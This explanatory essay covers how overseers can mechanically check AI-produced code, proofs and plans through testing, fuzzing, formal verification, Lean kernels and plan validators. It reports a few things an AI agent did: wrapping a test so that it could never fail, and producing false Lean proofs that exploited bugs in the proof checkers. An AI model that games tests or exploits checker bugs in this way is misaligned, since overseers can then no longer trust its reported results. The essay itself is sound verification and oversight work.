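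A property that must hold on every run needs to be stated only once, and a programming language can enforce some of these properties for every program written in it. The Rust compiler, for instance, rejects code that breaks its rules on memory use. According to *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, these rules prevent data races and many kinds of memory error, but programmers can mark parts of their code as "unsafe" and do things there that the compiler cannot fully check. Rust's standard library contains many such parts, so an open project is using several verification tools to prove that parts of the library are free of particular errors, such as reading past the end of a list.

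Breaking a universal property often makes a program crash, and a machine can detect a crash without any information about the program's purpose. Fuzzers use this to find faults by running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and recording which ones make it crash. A fuzzer could run the transfer function for years without finding the fault, because the function never crashes, so someone first has to add a check that the sum stays the same.

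### Property-based testing

A property-based test does this. The programmer describes what the inputs look like and states the property, and a framework searches for inputs that break it. In Hypothesis, a widely used framework for Python, a test of the transfer function might look like this:

```
@given(integers(0, 4), integers(0, 4), integers(1, 100))
def test_transfer(a, b, amount):
    balances = [100, 100, 100, 100, 100]
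    transfer(balances, a, b, amount)
    assert sum(balances) == 500
```

The first line specifies two account numbers from 0 to 4 and an amount from 1 to 100. Hypothesis picks values, runs the test, and repeats this up to 100 times by default. Suppose the test first fails when account 3 sends 57 to itself. Hypothesis then tries simpler inputs, keeping each one that still makes the test fail, and reports the simplest it has found. Here that would be account 0 sending 1 to itself, which makes the cause easy to see. The programmer still has to decide whether the program or the stated property is wrong.

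A passed test means only that the search found no counterexample. If a share *p* of all inputs reveals a fault, the chance that *n* independent random inputs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose the fault appears only when an account makes a transfer to itself. With five accounts, one random transfer in five does this, and the chance that 100 runs all miss the fault is about 2 in 10 billion. With a million accounts, only one transfer in a million does, and 100 purely random runs find the fault about once in 10,000 attempts. A 95% chance of finding a fault takes roughly 3/*p* runs, or three million with a million accounts.

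The choice of inputs therefore matters as much as the property. Hypothesis generates more of the values that often cause trouble, such as zero and the empty list, and programmers can narrow the range further. To find the pattern-matching bug, for example, a tester needs texts like "zabb". On average, one in 17,576 random four-letter texts using the whole alphabet ends in "abb". If the only letters are a, b and z, one in 27 does.

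matklad wrote a fuzzer for this bug after hearing that someone else's general-purpose one had missed it. The new fuzzer first found a different bug in the same version of the library and then the one matklad was looking for. matklad calls this weak evidence, because anyone who knows the bug can design the search around it, though the extra bug does suggest that the approach works more generally. The post also recommends treating any bug that escapes a fuzzer as a bug in the fuzzer, and improving the search before repairing the program.

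Rare faults are still hard to find this way, because a fault that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as many runs to find. Theorem Labs, a software verification company, has proposed a technique for which it says the work grows only with the logarithm of a fault's rarity, so each thousandfold increase in rarity would add the same amount of work. The technique combines random testing with partial evaluation, which means computing in advance whatever doesn't depend on the unknown input.

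### An agent that infers the properties

Someone still has to think of the properties. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, gave this job to an AI agent built on Claude. The agent reads a piece of Python code, its documentation, and other code that uses it. It infers from names, comments and descriptions what should always be true of one function or of several together. It then writes tests with Hypothesis and runs them. When a test fails, the agent considers whether the program or the test is at fault, and it writes a bug report only if it is confident that the bug is real.

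The agent also examines tests that pass, since a test can pass because it checks nothing. In one run, the agent had wrapped a whole test in code that caught every error, so the test could not fail. When the agent removed that code, the test failed and revealed a real bug. Even the sorting test that Maaz and colleagues use to illustrate their method checks only the order of the items, the pitfall that McConnell and colleagues warned about.

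The researchers ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on more than 100 popular Python packages and collected 984 bug reports. They reviewed 50 by hand and found that 56% described valid bugs and 32% described valid bugs important enough to report to a package's maintainers. With a sample of 50, the share of valid reports among all 984 could easily be ten points higher or lower, even if the sample was representative. Opus 4.1 then scored every report on a 15-point scale that the researchers had developed from their review. Among the top-scoring reports, 86% were valid and 81% were both valid and worth reporting.

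In a second round, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ten important packages, the researchers paid three experts to review the most serious reports, and the review took an average of one hour per bug. The researchers dropped every report that any expert doubted and reviewed the rest themselves. At that rate, the 984 reports from the first round would take one person about 25 working weeks. These models are more than a year old, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current ones would achieve. None of the figures measures missed bugs, because nobody knows how many bugs the packages contain.

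One of the agent's successes was in NumPy, the main Python library for numerical work. The function `numpy.random.wald` draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which produces only positive numbers. Claude wrote a test that every sample was positive and found that some were negative. The researchers traced the fault to a subtraction of two nearly equal numbers, which can leave little except rounding error. They rewrote the formula, which reduced the relative error by almost ten orders of magnitude, and NumPy's maintainers accepted the change. The negative samples exposed a loss of accuracy that probably also affected many positive samples, whose errors the test could not detect.

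The fix that Claude suggested for `wald` was wrong. Keles argues that bug reports are generally easier to check than fixes. A short program that shows the expected and actual behaviour is easy to verify, but a bug usually has many possible fixes, and judging them requires knowing how the software is meant to develop. Keles had filed more than 500 bug reports in about a month, sorting through them himself as far as possible, and only once had to discuss with maintainers whether something was really a bug. He still doubts that maintainers should spend time on a ten-year-old bug that no user has encountered, and he expects people to keep finding bugs faster than anyone can fix them.

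The agent's false alarm about `python-dateutil`, a library for working with dates, came from a seemingly safe invariant, that Easter falls on a Sunday. The agent found that the function `easter()` returned dates on other weekdays when it used the older Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that this was intended. In 2024, for example, Orthodox Easter fell on Sunday 5 May, which is 22 April in the Julian calendar. The function returns 22 April, but Python works out the weekday as if that were a modern calendar date and gets Monday, so the test fails although the date is correct. Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code depends on an unstated assumption, only the maintainers can decide which property is right.

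Some properties that aren't strict invariants can still reveal bugs. A hash function turns data of any length into a short code, and the agent tested one by checking that different inputs received different codes. Some inputs must share a code, because there are more possible inputs than codes, but two inputs rarely do if the function is good. This function gave the same code to every list, which was a real bug.

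### Searching for broken invariants

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs. It defines these bugs as violations of the implicit rules, or invariants, that govern how a piece of software should work.

The first method is agentic code review, in which the model reads the source code, forms hypotheses about what might be wrong, and tests them. The second is an informal correctness proof, in which the model tries to argue in ordinary language that the code always respects an invariant. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each place where the argument fails points to a possible bug. The third is fuzzing, with the model supplying the properties to check. The fourth is symbolic execution, in which an engine runs the program with symbols in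 place of actual values. If a branch runs only when 3*x* + 1 = 22, the engine passes that equation to a solver, which returns *x* = 7. A fuzzer might need billions of attempts to find the same value.

The researchers collected 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, reports that nine came from the database SQLite, eight from an image library and four from two compression programs. Claude Mythos 5 received the code as it was before the fix, and each method had three runs per bug. In half of the trials the researchers also told the model which invariant the code broke. A bug counted as found if the model submitted an input on which the old and the repaired program behaved differently, so the repaired program served as the reference. The number of bugs found, out of 21, was:

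| Method | Without the invariant | With the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The two simplest methods, which rely mainly on the model's own reading, did best. Anthropic attributes this to language models being good at working out what code is meant to do and which invariants it should respect. The results for symbolic execution support this explanation. Pogorelec notes that the model found all 13 bugs by reading the source code, and the engine confirmed only two. Without the invariant, the model found 11 bugs in plain code review but none when working with the engine, so the engine may have hindered the model. Fuzzing found only one bug even with the invariant, which suggests that random search rarely reached the inputs that trigger the bugs.

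Supplying the invariant raised the score for informal proofs from 8 to 21. Without it, a model has to guess what to prove and may spend its effort on conditions the code never breaks. An overseer would probably gain less, because the researchers supplied exactly the invariant they knew was broken, whereas an overseer would have a long list of invariants and not know which ones to focus on. With only 21 bugs, the difference between 20 and 21, or even between 8 and 11, could be due to chance.

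Newer models found many more of the bugs in code review without the invariant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory may explain part of the improvement, since Antipov (2026) notes in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that the newer models remembered some of the old bugs. It cannot explain everything, because the models also found 316 other bugs in the old code, 127 of which were neither known nor fixed.

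The researchers then used the methods to look for unknown bugs in current software. In Apple's macOS, they found that any user could change who owned system files and so take full control of the computer. The latest hardware protections for memory could not prevent this, because the attack involved no memory error. In Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that checks its basic software, an attacker could swap that software after it was checked and before it was loaded. The check and the loading could each work as designed and still violate the global invariant that the software that runs must be the software that passed the check.

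Two other targets were themselves mechanical checks. The Linux kernel lets users load small programs into it, and a component called the eBPF verifier has to reject any that could be dangerous. Informal proofs revealed more than a hundred errors in the verifier. One involved a rule that certain pointers, or memory addresses, are never zero. The rule is correct for a pointer's full 64 bits, but the verifier also applied it to comparisons of only the lower 32. Those can all be zero when the full number is not, as in 4,294,967,296. As a result, the verifier had accepted some dangerous programs since 2020. Similarly, according to Faisal, the Rust compiler had for more than seven years accepted a five-line program that reads memory after freeing it. Memory safety is a universal property of ordinary programs, but rejecting every unsafe program is a program-specific property of a compiler or verifier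 meant to enforce memory safety.

Anyone can check a model's claim to have found a bug by running the program on an input that triggers it. Less clear-cut cases still need human help. For example, the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who is not a Rust expert, asked developers who know the language to confirm the bug before he reported it.

Fuzzing may also work better when it targets one invariant at a time. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a system called CODE-AUGUR, in which an agent that judges code to be secure must write the invariants behind that judgment into the program as assertions. One such assertion is that two records of the number of channels must agree. A fuzzer then tries to break each assertion, favouring inputs that bring it closer to doing so. On two collections of known vulnerabilities, this found between 34% and 370% more bugs than the best existing tools. These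 figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because the bugs and the scoring differ. But unlike code review, the method leaves approved code with assertions that a machine can keep testing.

### Proofs that cover every input

No amount of testing can cover all inputs. The number of possible files under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. A proof can cover every input because it follows from the code. Suppose a program writes to a list of ten slots, starting at slot 0, moving up by one each time and stopping before slot 10. Every write then lands within the list, whatever the program writes. Proofs about real programs combine very many such steps.

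In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported proofs of this kind for 123 open-source libraries, made with the company Theorem. The project began with existing fuzz tests from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for testing open-source software. Each test has an entry point, a small piece of code that passes an input to a library and checks for failures. The researchers turned the expected result of each test into a formal statement that, for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks.

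The proofs are too long for people to read. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines in total, including about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. In the compiler example from Namjoshi and Zuck, an expert needed more than a year for 10,000 lines. The attempt to prove that the libraries could not crash also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, and let certain inputs write past the end of a block of memory. Claude wrote fixes for the bugs it found, so some of the proofs apply to the repaired code and not to the versions people were using. For other targets, Claude did not produce a proof.

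Each proof applies only to a program compiled for RISC-V processors. Most desktop computers and servers use other kinds of processors, for which the compiler produces different instructions. The program must run as a single thread, doing one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory. The proof uses a mathematical model of Linux, so the result depends on the real system behaving as the model does. The proof does not cover functions that the fuzz test never calls.

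Even where the conditions hold, a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. A decompressor that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy the no-crash statement. The proof covers program-specific properties only where the author of the fuzz test wrote them as assertions, such as that decoding encoded data returns the original. For one target, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows the published description of its format.

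A proof about a compiled program has the advantage of not depending on the compiler being free of bugs. A proof about source code can also leave out software that the program needs to run. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of zlib that had been proved correct in Lean. The proof didn't cover Lean's runtime, the supporting software that runs Lean programs, and the fuzzing found a memory error there.

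Eight days after Anthropic's report, the security firm Zellic released a proof for x86, a much more common type of processor than RISC-V. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes it as probably the first published machine-checked proof to cover a whole Linux process running a 64-bit x86 program. The program contains its own copy of glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, so the proof also covers the library code. Leip notes that x86 instructions are considerably harder to model than RISC-V instructions.

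## Proofs: false consequences and machine-checked steps

An overseer can't test a mathematical proof by running it on a few inputs, and a wrong proof may read very well. In 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao said that flawed AI proofs often looked perfect on the surface and that their errors were subtle but "really stupid" once spotted, according to The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*. AI systems have since produced correct proofs of famous open problems, but fluent writing is still no evidence that a proof is right. To catch a wrong proof without relying on close reading, a critic can show that the argument would also prove something false, or the author can write the proof in a form that a machine can check step by step.

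### Arguments that prove too much

Tao describes the critic's method in an essay on local and global errors in mathematical papers. A local error is a step that doesn't follow from what came before. A global error concerns the whole argument, which would prove something false if it were valid. Tao's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. A supposed proof that would also work for *n* = 2 must be wrong, because 3² + 4² = 5².

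A shorter example is this argument that the square root of every whole number *k* above 1 is irrational, meaning no fraction equals it. Suppose √*k* = *p*/*q* in lowest terms. Then *p*² = *kq*², so *k* divides *p*². Therefore *k* divides *p*, and *p* = *km* for some whole number *m*. Substituting this gives *q*² = *km*², so *k* divides *q* for the same reason. Then *p* and *q* share the factor *k*, so the fraction was not in lowest terms. For *k* = 2 this is the standard textbook proof. For *k* = 4 it would prove that √4, which is 2, is irrational, so the argument contains an error somewhere.

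A counterexample to the conclusion, like *k* = 4, is the simplest of Tao's tests. If the author then restricts the theorem to numbers that are not perfect squares, the theorem becomes true and has no counterexample. But the proof is still wrong, because it never uses the new condition and its steps would still cover *k* = 4. Tao's test for this case is to look for a crucial hypothesis that the argument never uses. A valid proof does use the condition. Every prime divides *p*² an even number of times, but if *k* is not a perfect square, some prime divides *kq*² an odd number of times, so *p*² and *kq*² cannot be equal.

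Tao also recommends looking for a parallel argument, in which the same steps lead to a false conclusion in a different setting. For example, a supposed proof of Fermat's Last Theorem might use only rules of algebra that hold for all positive numbers, including irrational ones. It would then also prove that no positive numbers satisfy *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³, but *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = ∛2 do. A valid proof therefore has to use some property of whole numbers.

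Global errors are quicker to find because the critic only needs to know what an argument uses and what else it would prove. This matters when there are many arguments to judge. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* mentions that a prize announced in 1908 attracted 621 incorrect proofs in its first year. Checking whether each one would also cover exponent 2 takes far less time than finding its first bad line.

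Errors exposed by a global objection are also harder to repair. An author can often fix a local error by justifying one step better. But when a global objection shows that a proof's strategy would also prove a false statement, any repair that keeps the strategy has the same problem, so the author needs a new idea that separates the true case from the false one.

The objection shows that an error exists but not where it is. Sometimes the counterexample helps to find it. With *k* = 4, *p* = 2 and *q* = 1, the equation *p*² = *kq*² is true and 4 divides *p*² but not *p*, so the mistake is the step from "*k* divides *p*²" to "*k* divides *p*". This works when each line is a claim about particular numbers, but in a long abstract argument people may be unable to find the flaw.

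### Which of these tests a machine can run

A computer can search for counterexamples whenever it can calculate both sides of a claim. In the square-root example, it would find nine counterexamples between 2 and 100. More abstract claims require someone to construct a counterexample, and language models are now fairly good at this. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a project in which Claude agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and so caught several false statements early.

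In one case, about an hour and a half before the project finished, another agent objected to a lemma (a smaller result used to prove a larger one) that Claude had already approved. The lemma relied on the assumption that two maps must be equal if multiplying each by a number *r* gives the same result. That isn't always true. On a clock face, for example, 3 o'clock and 9 o'clock are different, but doubling either gives 6. Claude rechecked its argument, found the mistake and decided to post a correction. Claude chose most of the excerpts in the document, and Anthropic did not independently verify their mathematics, so they don't show how often the agents caught or missed false statements.

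If a proof is formal, a machine can easily find an unused hypothesis by deleting it and checking whether the proof still passes. In ordinary prose, an author may use a hypothesis without mentioning it, so a reader has to work out where it matters. One Claude agent did this for a statement about a prime *p* that excluded *p* = 2, and found the step that needs the exclusion. An unused hypothesis doesn't prove an error, since some theorems assume more than they need. The critic also has to show that the theorem is false without the hypothesis.

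Parallel arguments depend most on expertise, because the critic must recognise that the steps carry over to another setting and know that the conclusion is false there. If the original proof uses *n* > 2 in a place the critic overlooked, the objection is a false alarm.

A wrong proof can also pass all of these tests. In June 1993 Andrew Wiles presented what he believed was a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Two months into an intensive review by several mathematicians, a question from one of them exposed a serious gap. The theorem is true, so no counterexample could have revealed the gap. Wiles spent about a year repairing the proof, partly with his former student Richard Taylor, and published the 129-page result in 1995.

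### The record of human review

*Errors in Proofs* (Lamport, 2019) uses 84 reviews by the algebraist George Bergman to estimate how many errors remain in published mathematics. Bergman wrote them for *Mathematical Reviews*, which covers articles that have already passed refereeing. He read the papers carefully, and few papers get such a thorough review. Lamport judged that 28 of the reviews, a third, reported an error in something the author had believed to be correct. For 11 of these papers, or 13% of all 84, a stated result was also wrong.

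Lamport published the note partly to correct his claim, made in talks over the previous ten years, that about a third of refereed papers contained incorrect theorems. The data come from one reviewer, Bergman, who mostly covered one field and may have missed some errors. Lamport also had to decide whether each mistake was an error or a misprint. Among the first 51 papers, eight had incorrect results, two of them because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had found errors. A referee who checked only the new arguments in those two papers would have had no reason to object.

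Other estimates are rougher. Greiffenhagen cites a 1935 list of 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians and an editor's partly joking remark that half of all mathematics papers are flawed.

### How a kernel checks a proof

In theory, a proof is a series of steps that each follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, but in practice mathematicians write prose that leaves out most of the steps. Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues call this difference striking in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*. A proof assistant such as Lean needs every step, though its commands, called tactics, can fill in many of them automatically. The result must still be a complete proof in a simple formal language, which a comparatively small program called the kernel then checks.

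Lean represents a proof of "if *P* then *Q*" as a function that turns any proof of *P* into a proof of *Q*. A two-step argument then looks like this:

```
theorem chain (P Q R : Prop)
    (h1 : P → Q) (h2 : Q → R) (p : P) : R :=
  h2 (h1 p)
```

The theorem states that if *P* implies *Q*, *Q* implies *R*, and *P* is true, then *R* is true. The last line is the proof. The kernel checks that `h1` takes a proof of *P* and that `p` is one, so `h1 p` proves *Q*. `h2` takes a proof of *Q*, so the whole expression proves *R*, which matches the stated conclusion. If the author had skipped a step and written `h2 p`, the kernel would have rejected it, because `h2` takes a proof of *Q* and `p` proves only *P*.

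*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, describes the full procedure. The kernel receives a list of axioms, definitions and theorems. For each theorem, it checks that the name is new and that the statement is properly formed, with no undefined variables. It then works out what the supplied proof establishes and compares that with the statement. The two may be worded differently, as long as applying definitions and calculating turns one into the other, as with 2 + 2 and 4.

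In Lean, the faulty argument about square roots would fail at an identifiable step. Lean's library has a theorem for going from "*k* divides *p*²" to "*k* divides *p*", but using it requires a proof that *k* is prime, and there is none for a general *k*. Lean would reject the argument there even if nobody had thought of *k* = 4. A rejection doesn't show that the claim being proved is false, though, because the proof may only be missing a step.

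A proof is correct if every step is correct, because the rules of inference derive only true statements from true ones. If the axioms are true, a first theorem that relies only on them is true. The next theorem relies only on the axioms and the first theorem, so it is true as well, and the same reasoning applies to every later theorem, however long the list is.

A proof in ordinary prose lacks this guarantee, even if every page looks right. A word can change meaning between page 4 and page 90, a condition introduced early may no longer hold later, and a case dismissed with "similarly" may not follow by the same argument. In Lean, every name refers to one definition or theorem, and anyone who uses a theorem must prove that its conditions hold.

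An overseer therefore doesn't need to trust whoever or whatever produced the proof. Tactics can be arbitrarily complicated and full of bugs, because the kernel checks what they produce. Programmers call this design the de Bruijn criterion, after the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains that the aim is to concentrate trust in a small amount of code that people can inspect, not to remove the need for trust. The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one the author intended. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) also points out that a passed Lean proof doesn't show that the prose it came from is correct.

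### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

In August 2026 Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. People supplied the one-line statement of the theorem and occasional comments on priorities. The proof contains 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas and about 13 million lines of code, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. According to the project's documentation, nobody has refereed it as mathematics. It would also be tedious to read because about two in five of the theorem statements in its proof files exactly repeat another.

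Checking a proof of this size takes a powerful machine. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise the same theorem, describes his attempt in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena. His computer quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't confirm anything until he had seen the code compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there. A complete build on a machine of this size takes 5 hours and 52 minutes, according to Anthropic's document. That is a lot of computing for one check, but several mathematicians needed two months to find the gap in Wiles's first version.

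Rechecking finished proofs takes less work than building a project, because building also runs the tactics that construct the proofs. On the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of proof checkers, the official kernel took about 34 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib in late November 2026, and the fastest alternative took about one minute. The official kernel took 11 minutes to check a formal proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations, which describe fluid flow.

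The Fermat project also had to meet a global condition, namely that its proofs could not rely on one another in a circle. The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that compiled each theorem's proof separately and assumed that any other theorems used in the proof were true. If the proof of A relies on B and the proof of B relies on A, both pass, although neither theorem has been established. When the platform marked the final theorem as proved, one agent therefore told the team that the honest description was still "pending the independent re-check".

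That recheck was meant to include a search for such circles, using the same kind of test that exposes contradictory price comparisons. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single Lean project. The build fails if the dependencies form a circle, or if the final theorem depends on a `sorry` (Lean's marker for a missing proof) or on any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. A tool called comparator confirmed that the final theorem's statement matched a reference copy, and nanoda, a separate version of the kernel written in another programming language, accepted the whole proof.

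### When the kernel is wrong

A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by 1 when odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The kernel accepted the proof, but the proof was invalid.

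In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, traces the fault to how the kernel processed certain complicated definitions. It built and checked an auxiliary version of the definition, but this version could leave out parts of the original, which were then not checked. Lean's normal input process would have caught the faulty part, so the proof used code that sent the definition directly to the kernel.

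On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz proof to a short proof of `False`, which a sound kernel can never accept. This showed that the kernel as a whole was unsound. Every statement follows from `False`, so the kernel would have accepted any theorem and its negation. A reader didn't need to know anything about the Collatz conjecture to see the problem. The developers pushed a fix an hour after the report.

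The proof had also passed nanoda. Kumar used a week-old version with a different bug, which nanoda's developers had just fixed, and the proof put its faulty part where neither program would catch it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. De Moura concludes that independent kernels still help, because the false proof needed a separate bug in each, but that users must keep both up to date. Two kernels would rarely fail on the same proof if they failed at random, but they protect less well against someone who searches for bugs and combines them deliberately.

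More kernel bugs came to light in August, some through OpenAI's internal models. The release notes in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) also record whether nanoda was affected:

| Fault in the official kernel | Did nanoda share the problem? |
|---|---|
| July: unchecked parts of certain definitions | No, but an unrelated bug in an older version let the Collatz proof through |
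| August: a faulty test of whether an expression is a proposition | Yes, it accepted the same false proof |
| August: a shortcut that treated A and C as equal because both had matched B | No, it rejected both false proofs |
| August: memory corruption when a counter overflowed | No, it doesn't use the same supporting software |

Lawrence Paulson, one of the main developers of the proof assistant Isabelle, is sceptical about independent checkers. On 30 July, he wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) that he knew of no case where one had detected an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. The August notes weaken this objection, since nanoda rejected two false proofs that the official kernel had accepted. However, OpenAI's models had already found the bug, and an agent wrote the false proofs to exploit it, so nanoda confirmed a known problem.

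Paulson prefers an older design that doesn't store proofs. Theorems are a protected data type, and only the program's inference rules can create them. This saves memory and keeps much of the machinery out of the kernel. But a mistake in one of those rules would still allow the program to create false theorems, and Paulson notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes the check marks in the editor as sufficient for everyday work. For proofs that may be intended to mislead, among which it includes unreviewed AI-generated ones, it recommends listing the axioms a theorem depends on, which reveals unfinished steps elsewhere, and using comparator with an external checker. The company Trail of Bits demonstrated the weakness of the check marks in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), in which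 a nonsensical proof received them because of a bug outside the kernel's logic.

Since October 2026, Lean has come with four additional kernels, and a single command can run all of them. One, con-leche, has a formal proof that it is consistent and so can never accept a proof of `False`. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche itself. However, the proof assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent, and the official kernel checked it, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a mistake through.

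Con-leche could also go wrong because of a bug in the software that compiles and runs it. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate it into the language Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same checking method. A compiler bug that affects one version is unlikely to affect the other. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that when an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. By early December, Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to.

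## Plans: order, resources and preconditions

A plan describes actions that nobody has taken yet, so an overseer can't run it like a program. But a machine can simulate it if someone first writes down the starting state, the goal, and each action's preconditions (what must be true just before it) and effects (what it changes). For example, driving a truck from Paris to London has the precondition that the truck is in Paris. Its effects are that the truck is in London and no longer in Paris. If the next step is to load a parcel onto the truck in Paris, the simulation fails at that step because the truck has left, although the step looks sensible on its own.

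*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) gives exact definitions of executable and valid plans. A plan starts in state *s*₀ and consists of actions *a*₁ to *a*_T. Each action *a*ₜ turns the state *s*ₜ₋₁ into a new state *s*ₜ, but only if its preconditions hold in *s*ₜ₋₁. The plan is executable if the preconditions hold at every step, and valid if the final state also satisfies the goal. The goal test is needed because an empty plan is always executable.

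### An overdrawn tank and a double booking

Suppose a repair crew has 100 litres of diesel in a tank and three tasks that need 40, 35 and 30 litres. Each task's precondition is that the tank holds enough diesel for it, and its effect is to remove that amount.

| Task | Litres needed | In the tank before | In the tank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the road | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| Pump out the cellar | 35 | 60 | 25 |
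| Run the generator | 30 | 25 | 5 litres short |

Any one or two of the tasks are feasible, since the two largest together need only 75 litres. All three need 105 litres, so no order works.

Now suppose the crew also has a 20-litre can and can empty it into the tank whenever there is room. Supply is then 120 litres, more than enough, but the plan can still fail. If refilling is the first step, the tank is full and the can doesn't fit. If it is the last step, it comes too late for the generator. Stepping through the plan reveals both faults, which comparing the totals would miss.

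People can be overcommitted in the same way. Suppose the page on the cellar assigns Lena to the pump on Monday from 9 to 12. The page on the generator requires the duty electrician from 11 to 1, and a rota in the appendix lists Lena as Monday's duty electrician. Any two of these pages are compatible, but all three together put Lena in two places at 11. A machine can find the clash by replacing each role with a name and sorting each person's bookings by start time, as with the school timetable. It then only has to compare neighbouring bookings, because if none of those overlap, no others do.

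### VAL, a standard plan validator

Researchers usually write planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, using two files. The domain file defines the types of objects and the available actions, and the task file lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*).

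VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) takes these two files and a plan. According to *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), it tests whether each action's preconditions hold and then compares the final state with the goal. It also reports the first failing step and its unmet preconditions. In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) too look only for the first invalid action, because the state after an impossible action is undefined and later errors may just be consequences of the first.

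Finding a plan can mean searching through a huge number of possible action sequences, but validating one takes a single pass. Validation becomes harder when quantities change continuously, like the charge in a battery. *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (2011) proves that no program can validate every plan in PDDL+, a very general version of the planning language PDDL, because it would have to solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops). In practice, the validator VAL handles the better-behaved cases by numerical simulation.

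A validator can have bugs too. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) describes a validator with a formal proof of correctness. This validator gave the same verdict as VAL in every test case and never took more than a second per plan. The paper also reports that VAL rejects some valid plans if the user sets its time tolerance too large.

### Language models propose and a validator decides

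*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework in which a language model proposes a plan and a set of critics examines it. Hard critics, such as the validator VAL, test causal order, timing and resources. Soft critics, which may be language models, judge style and preferences. The model receives the objections and tries again until at least the hard critics all accept the plan or the attempts run out.

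On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's unaided plans were valid. When the plan validator VAL returned errors to the model for up to 15 rounds, the success rate reached 82% in Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, and 70% in a delivery problem. It reached only about 10% in a version of Blocksworld with disguised names, because the model rarely proposed a plausible plan.

The latest language models can plan, contrary to earlier claims. Corrêa and colleagues gave models 360 new and much harder tasks and checked every plan with the validator VAL. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best specialised planner, given 30 minutes per task, solved 234. Some valid plans had more than 200 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 tasks, and an overseer without a validator would have to read the plans to find the faulty ones.

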